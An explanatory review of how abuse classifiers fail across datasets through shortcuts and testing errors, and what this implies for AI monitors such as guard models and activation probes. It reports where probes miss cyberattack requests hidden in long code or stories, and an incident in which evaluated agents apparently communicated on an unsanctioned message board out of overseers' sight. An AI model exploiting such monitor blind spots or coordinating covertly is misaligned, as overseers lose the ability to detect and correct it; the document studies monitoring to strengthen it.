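# What cross-dataset failures in abuse detection teach about AI monitors facing new kinds of misbehaviour

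## How abuse classifiers and AI monitors are built and scored

Abuse detection is the automatic classification of online posts as hateful, abusive, toxic or offensive. Researchers have worked on it since the early 2010s, and platforms use it to remove posts or decide which ones a human moderator should see. An AI monitor similarly examines an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity, and flags misuse by a user or misbehaviour by the model.

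AI monitors, like abuse detectors, are classifiers. Both give a piece of material a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to trigger action. Both are built on what their builders knew about bad cases at the time, but they have to catch cases that come later. Abuse classifiers that score well on held-back posts from their own dataset have a long record of doing much worse on other datasets, other platforms and later years. Whether AI monitors will also do much worse on a new kind of misbehaviour depends partly on how people build and score the two.

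### From posts to a trained classifier

Nearly every abuse classifier starts from a dataset of labelled posts. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) cites estimates that hateful and offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, so annotators working through a random sample would read mostly harmless text. Dataset builders therefore usually search for keywords or collect the posts of users they suspect of hate. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) began with a list of words and phrases from the website Hatebase. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used the listed terms, collected 85.4 million of those users' tweets, and drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets containing a listed term.

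The next step is to define what counts as abuse. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. They kept a separate category for tweets that were offensive but not hateful, and told annotators that a slur alone did not make a tweet hate speech. Few teams are so open about their instructions. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) found detailed guidelines for only 16 of 63 public datasets, and none for 27.

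Annotators then apply the definition. Davidson and colleagues had at least three paid online workers label each tweet and used the majority label. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech, although every tweet contained a term from the hate speech list. *HateDay* (2024) describes a stricter routine, in which three annotators per language or country completed a practice round of 100 posts before labelling 20,000 tweets. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but high agreement is easier to reach on a random sample, where most tweets are plainly harmless. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reports that agreement can be low even with detailed guidelines. Some builders resolve disagreements by taking the majority label, while others label a post hateful if even one annotator does, so the same annotations can give a post opposite labels.

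The last step before training is to split the data. *HateCheck* (2020), which introduced a suite of tests for hate speech classifiers, used 80% of each of two Twitter datasets for training, 10% for choices made during development and 10% for the final test. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of English text, by adjusting its internal weights to bring its outputs closer to the annotators' labels. Only 5 to 6% of the tweets were hateful, so errors on those tweets counted more in training. Such a classifier outputs a score, and a cutoff, often 50%, turns the score into a label.

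A final test of this kind is an in-dataset test. As Yin and Zubiaga point out, it assumes that training posts, test posts and future posts all come from the same distribution. A random split guarantees this only for the training and test posts. Both were collected with the same keywords and labelled under the same guidelines, so a good score shows that the classifier would do well on more posts collected and labelled that way, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

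### Three kinds of AI monitor

The easiest monitor to set up is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The developer gives it the material to check and a prompt describing what to look for, and a program extracts the verdict from the reply. The developer doesn't need to gather training examples. However, a second model must read everything, which could double the cost of running the system if that model is as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of monitors for cyberattack requests.

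A guard model is a language model given further training for this one task, and it is built much like an abuse classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) starts with a written policy of nine categories, including violence, self-harm and attempts to override a model's instructions. The Qwen Team fine-tuned existing Qwen models on 1.19 million labelled samples, some from people and some from language models. Several models labelled much of the data by vote, and their combined labels matched a human-labelled sample with an F1 score above 0.9 (explained below). The team also paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as making a bomb and making a cake, so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Relying on that word would be a shortcut, meaning the use of a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no lasting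 connection with what the model is meant to detect.

A probe works from the inside of the monitored model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version, the developer learns one list of weights *w*, multiplies it with the activations *x* at each of the *n* tokens, and takes the average:

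score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

The probe flags the text if its score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes are roughly as accurate as a prompted language model and use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that developers now run probes as misuse monitors in live products.

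Researchers have not settled which design detects best. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary experiments in which probes beat both prompted language models and guard models at recognising harmful prompts, though the prompted models were small or are now old. Kramár and colleagues found no method that performed best on all their test sets. They got good results by having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

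### One table of 1,000 posts

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 are abusive, and flags 125.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Most of the measures that researchers report for classifiers and monitors come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
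|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are abusive | 80 / 125 | 0.64 |
| Recall | Share of abusive posts that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
| Miss rate | Share of abusive posts that it does not flag | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless posts that it flags | 45 / 900 | 0.05 |
| F1, abusive class | Precision and recall combined | 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) | 0.71 |
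| F1, harmless class | The same, with "harmless" as the target | 2 × 0.977 × 0.95 / (0.977 + 0.95) | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of the two F1 scores | (0.71 + 0.96) / 2 | 0.84 |

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a high F1. Macro-F1 gives the rare and common classes equal weight. A classifier that flagged nothing would label 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly, for an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47. Many papers multiply the score by 100 and report it in points. On that scale, the two BERT classifiers in *HateCheck* scored about 70 in macro-F1 on held-out tweets.

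Averages that favour the common classes can hide poor performance on rarer ones. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate speech class, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61. Scores can also mislead when abuse is common in the dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski observe that if 70% of a dataset is hate speech, a rule that flags every post has 70% precision and perfect recall.

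The remaining two measures depend on how the classifier ranks posts, not on the threshold. AUC is the probability that a random abusive post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 posts contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 of them, the classifier flagged the abusive post and not the harmless one, so their order is right. In 20 × 45 = 900 it did the reverse. In the other 20,700 pairs, both posts fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show which one scored higher. The AUC could therefore be anything from 0.76 to 0.99.

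Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It is calculated by ranking the posts from highest score to lowest, taking the precision down to each abusive post, and averaging those values over all 100 abusive posts. If the first three abusive posts are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the first three values are 1, 1 and 0.75. A random ranking has an average precision of about the prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly bad, which is 0.10 here. An average precision of 0.35 would be well above chance on these posts but no better than chance on a dataset in which 35% of posts are abusive.

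A monitor can have a high AUC on new material and still perform poorly at its old threshold. If every score drops by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but fewer bad cases score above the threshold, so the miss rate rises. Because operators have to set a threshold in advance, the miss rate and false alarm rate at that threshold are a better guide than AUC to how the monitor will perform in use.

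### Four changes between training and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) formally defines it as a change in P(*x*, *y*), the joint probability of inputs *x* and labels *y*. This definition covers very different problems, four of which matter here.

The inputs can change while the meaning of the label stays the same. Formally, P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label given the input, does not. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a classifier trained on tweets, which have a strict length limit, may do worse on longer text. Longer inputs can also cause a monitor to fail. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests surrounded by very large amounts of code. The probe that takes a plain average over tokens missed 14% of short attacks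 and 99% of long ones, because a few harmful tokens hardly move an average over hundreds of thousands. A probe that learns to give some tokens more weight missed 10% of short attacks but still missed 88% of long ones.

Prevalence can change even when abusive and harmless posts each look the same as before. In the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, on average 36.7% of posts are abusive, compared with probably less than 1% on real platforms. At 1% prevalence, the classifier in the table would have a precision of about 14% if its miss and false alarm rates stayed the same. The mix of training examples also affects monitors. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the guard model became more permissive and let borderline cases through. Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed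 attack when they chose the threshold. A change in prevalence is the easiest of the four changes to handle, because *Shift Happens* gives a formula that corrects a classifier's probabilities once the new prevalence is known, though the correction does not make the classifier better at telling the classes apart.

The definition of a label can change, so that the same input should now get a different label. Yin and Zubiaga compare the guidelines of several hate speech datasets. Waseem and Hovy, who published a widely used collection of tweets in 2016, count a racial or sexist slur as enough to make a tweet hateful. Davidson and colleagues would often have labelled the same tweet merely offensive. The Qwen Team's largest guard model has a "controversial" category, which the user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis test set, the model scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict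 mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAIModeration, it scored higher in loose mode, with 81.3 against 68.8 in strict mode. The model and prompts were the same in both modes, so the differences of 12 to 15 points came from the definition of unsafe. Newer guard models such as *SingGuard* (2026) try to handle changing definitions by taking the current rules as an input each time they run.

Finally, a new kind of bad case can appear, one the builders had no examples of. Standard lists of distribution shifts tend to leave this out, and *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) adds it as a separate change. It overlaps with the first change, since a new kind of abuse is also a new kind of input. A useful test is whether the offence itself is new or only the form it takes. Davidson and colleagues' classifier did well on anti-black racism and homophobia, which were common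 in its training data, but missed a tweet demanding that Chinatown be bulldozed. This is a mild example, because anti-Chinese abuse was rare in that data but perhaps not absent.

In a test of AI monitors, Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests inside stories, a format they had kept out of training. The probe they selected for further study missed 42% of these, compared with 9% of plain short attacks. This was mostly a change in format, whereas a July 2026 incident came closer to a new kind of misbehaviour. METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. No monitor of the agents' written reasoning was running on that evaluation. OpenAI's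 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current system would have caught the activity early, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall on these same behaviours.

Nobody has that hindsight before the first incident of its kind, so novel misbehaviour corresponds most closely to the fourth change. Misbehaviour is novel if its kind is absent from the examples used to build or tune a monitor. The evidence from abuse detection comes mainly from cross-dataset tests, in which researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. These tests usually mix all four changes.

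A classifier might be trained on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, then tested on a 2019 collection by Basile and colleagues that Yin and Zubiaga also describe. Both collections come from Twitter, but they draw on different search terms and accounts. The later one counts only hatred of women or immigrants as hateful, whereas the annotators of the earlier one tended to see sexist language as merely offensive. The share of hateful tweets probably differs too, since it is only 5% in the earlier collection, and some forms of hostility towards immigrants may be new to the classifier.

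In one set of experiments that Yin and Zubiaga review, fine-tuned BERT classifiers lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 across datasets. Such a loss doesn't directly predict how a monitor will do on novel misbehaviour. It can be large because two teams defined hate differently, even if the classifier copes well with unfamiliar kinds of abuse, or small because those kinds make up little of the test set. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar kinds of abuse, a test has to keep the platform, sampling and labelling guidelines fixed and withhold one kind of abuse from training.

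## The Waseem and Hovy tweets: a classifier that learned how the data were collected

The Waseem and Hovy tweets have the best-documented shortcuts of any dataset in abuse detection. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 16,914 tweets as sexist, racist or neither, and published the labels. Many teams used them, and the Association for Computational Linguistics has since given the paper a Test-of-Time award (ACL, 2026). Classifiers trained on these tweets reached F1 scores as high as 94 on held-back tweets from the same collection, but rarely got much above 60 on other datasets.

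### Why Waseem and Hovy searched for keywords

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites rates of abuse from 0.1% to 3% of tweets. At those rates, Waseem and Hovy would have had to read between 180,000 and 5.4 million random tweets to find their 5,355 sexist or racist ones.

They ran a keyword search instead. They first looked through tweets containing common slurs and terms for minorities, and noted which words, names and users kept appearing in the hateful ones. From this they drew up 17 search terms, including "islam terrorism", "gamergate", "WomenAgainstFeminism" and "MKR". The last is short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The search returned 136,052 tweets over two months, and nearly a third of those that Waseem and Hovy labelled were hateful.

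They argued that this method did more than save labour. A search for a word also returns harmless tweets that contain it, such as one objecting that a ban on Muslims would solve nothing, and these should stop a classifier from treating the word itself as a sign of hate. But that works only if the collection has enough harmless tweets on each topic, and on some topics it had very few. Waseem and Hovy noticed part of this problem. They reported that viewers of the cooking show had written many of the sexist tweets, and that "kat", the name of a contestant, was among their classifier's strongest signs of sexism.

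### Football, sport and three prolific authors

Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious because the tweets were easier to classify than they should have been. They trained the same simple classifier, FastText, on six datasets, after merging each dataset's categories into "abusive" and "not abusive". They also counted how many abusive posts contained at least one word from a list of abusive words.

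| Dataset | Source | Selection of posts | Abusive posts | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro-F1, in-dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia comments | Near-random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Near-random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Mixed | Near-random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Mixed | By topic | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | By topic | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
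| Kumar | Facebook | By topic | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

"Near-random" means a random sample to which the builders added abusive posts, such as those by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Abuse ought to be harder to detect when it contains no abusive words, and the scores mostly follow that pattern. The Waseem and Hovy tweets are an exception, because the classifier scored 80.5 on them even though fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain an abusive word.

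To find out what the classifier might be using instead, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with abuse:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [ P(word and abuse) / (P(word) × P(abuse)) ]

The value is high when a word appears in abusive posts much more often than chance would predict. In the Founta tweets, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" was eighth. Many of these tweets discussed whether women were fit to commentate on football, and almost all the tweets that used such words were sexist. The other two datasets selected by topic had similar quirks. In the Warner data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of posts alleging that Jews control the American media.

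A word can be tied to abuse in the data without the classifier relying on it, so Wiegand and colleagues tested the trained classifier directly on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged about 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were abusive. At least 325 of the 350 or so flags were therefore wrong, which means the classifier flagged at least 68% of the harmless tweets. A test on the original dataset could not have exposed this, because that dataset contained hardly any harmless tweets about football.

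Another shortcut was to recognise who wrote a tweet. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can learn one person's favourite subjects and phrases without seeing the account name. A random split puts tweets by the same person in both the training set and the test set, so recognising that person raises the score. Some teams also gave their classifiers information about each tweet's author, and reported good results that they had checked only on this dataset. Collections of attacks on AI models could contain the same kind of shortcut if some sources contribute only attacks and others only harmless prompts.

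Finally, Wiegand and colleagues measured how much a few words contributed to the score. From the 100 words most strongly associated with abusive tweets, they took 25 that had nothing to do with abuse, such as "announcer" and "football", and removed them from the data. Macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Either change affects only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Shortcuts probably contributed more than these drops suggest, because the researchers looked only at the top 100 words and the classifier could still recognise the prolific authors.

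### What happened on other datasets

Wiegand and colleagues then tested each of the six classifiers on the other five datasets. The macro-F1 scores for four of the classifiers are below, with in-dataset scores in brackets.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | (88.2) | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | (87.3) | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
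| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | (80.5) | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | (70.4) |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets lost between 19 and 28 points, several times the loss from removing 25 words, so picking out suspicious words by hand had uncovered only part of the problem. Some of the remaining loss may not come from shortcuts, since different teams' definitions of abuse still differ after the categories are merged.

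By contrast, the Kaggle classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments and still scored within two points of the Founta classifier on the Founta tweets. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to the near-random selection of posts in both datasets and the large share of explicit abuse. Swear words and insults are much the same on Wikipedia and Twitter, so what the classifier learned on one was useful on the other. But on the three datasets selected by topic, where more of the abuse is implicit, the Kaggle and Founta classifiers scored only 60 to 66.

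The amount of training data does not explain the pattern. The Razavi dataset has only 1,525 posts, less than a tenth as many as the Waseem and Hovy collection, but a classifier trained on it scored 72 on Kaggle and 73 on Founta.

A developer who chose between these classifiers by in-dataset score would have picked the worse one for most other data. The classifier trained on Kumar's Facebook posts scored 10 points lower on its own dataset than the Waseem and Hovy classifier did on its own. But on the four datasets that neither was trained on, the Kumar classifier averaged 63.5 and the Waseem and Hovy classifier 59.2.

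### Two record scores that came from testing errors

Other researchers had reported even higher scores on the same tweets. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-ran the two best published methods, by Badjatiya and colleagues and by Agrawal and Awekar. They reproduced the reported macro-F1 scores of 93.1 and 94.5, then found an error in each test.

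Badjatiya and colleagues trained their system in two stages. A neural network first learned a numerical representation of each word from the labelled tweets, and a second classifier then used those representations to predict the labels. The researchers held out the test tweets only in the second stage, so the word representations already contained information about the test labels. When Arango and colleagues kept the test tweets out of both stages, the score fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

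To make up for the shortage of hateful tweets, Agrawal and Awekar included each one three times. This is a common technique, but they made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets. If 15% of the tweets go into the test set at random, the chance that a hateful tweet there has at least one other copy in the training set is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%. The classifier could therefore get a high score by memorising tweets. When the data were split before copying, the score fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

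These corrected scores still came from training and testing on tweets from the same dataset. The two classifiers scored 47.5 and 47.2 on the 2019 collection by Basile and colleagues, where they missed about 87% of the hateful tweets.

Arango and colleagues also split the original tweets by author, so that nobody's tweets were in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 was 43.9 for the first method and 34.9 for the second, which caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets. These scores are for two classes, hateful or not, and the corrected scores are for three, so they are only roughly comparable. Splitting by author also partly separates topics, because prolific authors tend to return to the same subjects, and one person had written nearly all the racist tweets. The result therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of recognising authors from the effect of recognising topics. It does show that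 testing on authors who are absent from the training set can expose these shortcuts without a second dataset. Researchers have also split the same tweets by date, which checks for a different weakness.

The same team tried to fix the training data by allowing at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from the collection by Davidson and colleagues. The new training set was half the size of the old one, but macro-F1 on the Basile tweets rose from 47.5 to 51.6 for one method and from 47.2 to 54.1 for the other. F1 for the hateful class rose much more, from about 21 to 53 for the first method and from about 22 to 62 for the second.

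Arango and colleagues take this as evidence that a better spread of authors helps a classifier generalise, but their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. After the repair, the first classifier's miss rate fell from about 87% to 36%, but its false alarm rate rose from 4% to 58%. Its average accuracy on hateful and harmless tweets, with the two classes weighted equally, was 54% before the repair and 53% after, where random guessing gives 50%. It flagged more tweets but was no better at distinguishing hateful ones from harmless ones. The second classifier's average accuracy rose from 53% to 60%, but the author limit may not explain all of this gain, because the repair also brought in new tweets and raised the share of hateful examples from 32% to 42%.

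### Sampling method or source of the text

Wiegand and colleagues blamed the way builders selected posts, but their six datasets also came from different websites. Wikipedia editors, Facebook users and Twitter users write differently, however their posts are sampled. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore compared both sampling methods within each of two collections. One was the Kaggle collection of Wikipedia comments, and the other was a larger collection of 1.8 million posts from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each they drew three near-random samples of 20,000 posts and three samples of posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism".

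Selecting comments by topic made abuse harder to detect. On the Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with near-random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On Civil Comments it fell less, from 33.7 to 28.9. But the two sources differed by 32 points under near-random sampling, which is more than topic sampling lowered F1 on either one. The effect also depended on which topic was chosen. When Razo and Kübler narrowed the Civil Comments selection to posts that mention "Trump", F1 rose to 38.9, higher than with near-random sampling.

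They also cast doubt on the count of explicit abuse that Wiegand and colleagues had relied on. The extended word list used for that count matched 91% of the abusive Wikipedia comments in a near-random sample, but also 77% of the harmless ones. Three native speakers checked a shorter version of the list and rejected many entries, including "aloof" and "gossip". With a list the speakers had checked, the two sampling methods produced nearly equal shares of explicit abuse on Wikipedia, so explicitness could not explain the difference in scores there.

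This weakens the general claim that near-random sampling produces better classifiers. It doesn't affect the findings about the Waseem and Hovy tweets, which rest on how one classifier behaved on tweets about football and on a count of the tweets' authors. Razo and Kübler tested every classifier on posts from its own sample, to compare how hard the samples were to classify. They left to later work the question of how sampling affects a classifier's performance on other datasets.

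### How large the drop usually is

Several teams trained other classifiers on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, so their methods can be compared on roughly the same training data.

| Tested by | Classifier | Macro-F1, in-dataset | Macro-F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Recurrent network (LSTM) | 78 | 23 to 47 |
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Convolutional and recurrent network | 83 | 14 to 44 |
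| Wiegand and colleagues | FastText | 80.5 | 53 to 62 |
| Arango and colleagues | Recurrent network with decision trees | 73.1 | 47.5 |
| Arango and colleagues | Two-directional recurrent network | 79.6 | 47.2 |
| Swamy and colleagues | BERT | 87.6 | 53 to 60 |

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, compared four classifier designs, from logistic regression on short character sequences to neural networks. The designs scored within 7 points of each other when trained and tested on the same dataset, but none scored above 51 when tested on a different one. The researchers conclude that a classifier's design matters less than the data and the labelling criteria. The lowest scores, 11 to 14 on Wikipedia comments, are close to what flagging every comment would get, so the size of a drop depends partly on how rare abuse is in the new dataset.

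*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) reports that macro-F1 most commonly falls by 20 to 40 points across studies of this kind. Falls this large can occur even between datasets on the same subject. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), BERTweet, a BERT-style model trained on tweets, scored 87 on one sexism dataset and 52 on another. *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure of hate speech detectors.

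*Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) has the most useful figures for BERT itself. They trained a separate BERT classifier on each of four Twitter datasets and tested each classifier on all four. The losses ranged from 2 to 35 points, a slightly wider range than the 2 to 30 in Yin and Zubiaga's survey, and one score rose by 14 points.

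A classifier trained on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, produced that gain, scoring 77.4 on OLID and 91.6 on the Founta tweets. The score rose because the Founta tweets are easier. A classifier trained on the Founta tweets themselves scored 93.4 on them. The two datasets were also collected with similar search terms, so this was a mild test of transfer. Comparing a transferred classifier with one trained on the target data separates the difficulty of the new dataset from the loss caused by moving to it, whereas most reported drops combine the two.

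Researchers disagree about what makes a dataset good to train on. Swamy and colleagues found that datasets with more abusive posts produced classifiers that transferred better, but Wiegand and colleagues got the best transfer from Kaggle and Founta, the datasets with the smallest shares of abuse.

### Model changes that reduced the drop

Even BERT, which had already been trained on ordinary text, did not transfer well from the Waseem and Hovy tweets. On the Founta tweets, which both teams used for testing, Swamy and colleagues' BERT scored 58.2 and Wiegand and colleagues' FastText scored 60.9. The two teams' training data differed, because by the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded the Waseem and Hovy collection, Twitter or its users had removed so many tweets that only 17 racist ones were left. Still, these scores are no evidence that the stronger model had learned to ignore the shortcuts.

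BERT does seem to help on average across several datasets. In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) trained and tested classifiers on every pairing of three datasets: the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the Basile tweets, and posts from a project in which people and a model together produced difficult examples. On unseen datasets, ordinary BERT averaged 57.3 in macro-F1, while an older convolutional network averaged 51.9, even though it included a correction for over-reliance on words such as "women" and "jews".

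The same team then tried to make BERT rely less on misleading words. After each pass through the training data, their method looks for words that are strongly tied to a label in training but lead to mistakes on a small labelled sample from the new dataset. In the next pass, it adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ φ(*t*)²

Here φ(*t*) measures how much the word *t* influences the classifier's decision, the sum runs over the suspicious words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best version, which also penalised a fixed list of words for social groups, raised the average from 57.3 to 59.0.

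*Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by the same team, finds the suspicious words by training a separate classifier to tell the old dataset from the new one. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the method picked out "football", "sports" and "commentary" without help from a person. The penalty raised the average from 58.1 to 60.5 for a BERT model that had also been trained on unlabelled posts from the new dataset. Three other adaptation methods, developed for judging whether a text is positive or negative, lowered the average to between 53.8 and 55.2.

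Replacing an older network with BERT gained about 5 points, and penalising misleading words gained about 2 more, compared with typical drops of 20 to 40 points. Both penalty methods need posts from the new dataset. The first uses about 1,000 labelled posts, and the second uses thousands of unlabelled posts to find the misleading words and a small labelled set to choose its settings. A platform expanding to a new community can usually collect such a sample, but a developer cannot collect examples of a kind of misbehaviour that has not happened yet.

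## A Wikipedia toxicity classifier applied to kinds of abuse it was not trained on

Wiegand and colleagues' Wikipedia classifier did well on the Founta tweets and poorly on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but we can't tell from either score which tweets it missed. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) also trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from these two collections, but they counted the misses separately for each kind of abuse.

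### A good average with most sexist and racist tweets missed

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten online workers had judged each comment, and most of the ten had labelled 15,362 of the comments toxic, meaning rude, hateful or disrespectful enough that someone would probably leave the conversation. The test set contained four kinds of abusive tweets, plus harmless tweets from the Founta collection. The researchers left out the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled neither sexist nor racist, because some of those are abusive in other ways.

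| Kind of tweet | Number of tweets | Share flagged | Caught (approx.) | Missed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 27,150 | 94% | 25,500 | 1,600 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 4,965 | 62% | 3,100 | 1,900 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 3,430 | 26% | 900 | 2,500 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 1,976 | 35% | 700 | 1,300 |
| All four kinds | 37,521 | 80% | 30,200 | 7,300 |
| Harmless (Founta) | 53,851 | 4% | | |

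Macro-F1 on the whole test set was about 90, which would be a good score even for an in-dataset test. Recall over all the bad tweets was 80%. Both figures are high mainly because 72% of the bad tweets belong to the "abusive" class, which the classifier handled well. The plain average of the four recall figures is only 54%. If the classifier had missed every racist tweet, overall recall would have dropped to 79% and macro-F1 by less than one point.

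Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko therefore recommend reporting results for each class separately, including the harmless one. The advice still applies to much newer models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open language models on hate against ten target groups. One of them, Qwen3-4B, caught 52% of the hate against LGBTQ+ people but only 24% of the hate against Muslims. An AI monitor's overall recall can mislead in the same way if most of the test cases are of one familiar kind.

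To see what the classifier had learned, the researchers sorted the comments into 20 topics, using a standard statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. One topic consisted almost entirely of swear words and insults, and 97% of its comments were toxic. The classifier caught at least 99% of the bad tweets on this topic, whether they were abusive, hateful, sexist or racist. It also flagged about three-quarters of the harmless ones, though there were only about 50 of those. What it had learned about explicit words on Wikipedia carried over to Twitter almost perfectly, but most sexist and racist tweets didn't contain such words.

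### More data, a different mix, and fewer comments about editing

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then varied the training data, starting with its size. Five times, they compared training sets of 10,000 and 30,000 comments, each half toxic and half harmless. Tripling the data left the average result for every class unchanged. The extra Wikipedia comments were more of what the classifier had already seen. More data can still help with a kind of abuse that the dataset covers. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, found that detection of hateful English tweets improved markedly as they added training tweets from the same collection.

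Next, they kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of harmless ones, from an equal number to nearly ten times as many. With more harmless comments, the classifier raised fewer false alarms but missed more of all four kinds of abuse. Detection fell sharply for sexist, racist and hateful tweets and slightly for abusive ones. Macro-F1 did not reflect this trade-off, as it hardly changed, from 89.6 with equal classes to 89.9 with the full dataset.

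The third change concerned topics. Eleven of the 20 were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing pages, citing sources and deleting images, and they accounted for 58% of the harmless comments. When the researchers trained a classifier only on comments about these topics, it flagged far more harmless tweets, apparently because it had learned to treat anything unlike a discussion of editing as toxic. This shortcut came from the harmless examples, whereas the shortcuts "football" and "announcer" in the Waseem and Hovy tweets came from the abusive ones.

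Removing the Wikipedia-specific comments weakened the shortcut.

| Share flagged | All comments | Without harmless Wikipedia-specific comments | Without any Wikipedia-specific comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Harmless | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Removing only the harmless comments on these topics improved all five results. The change in class ratio can't explain this, because the earlier experiment showed that a smaller harmless share raises false alarms, and here false alarms fell. Macro-F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 89, so a test on that dataset alone would have shown no benefit. Removing every comment on these topics helped slightly less, but a dataset builder can do it before paying for labels.

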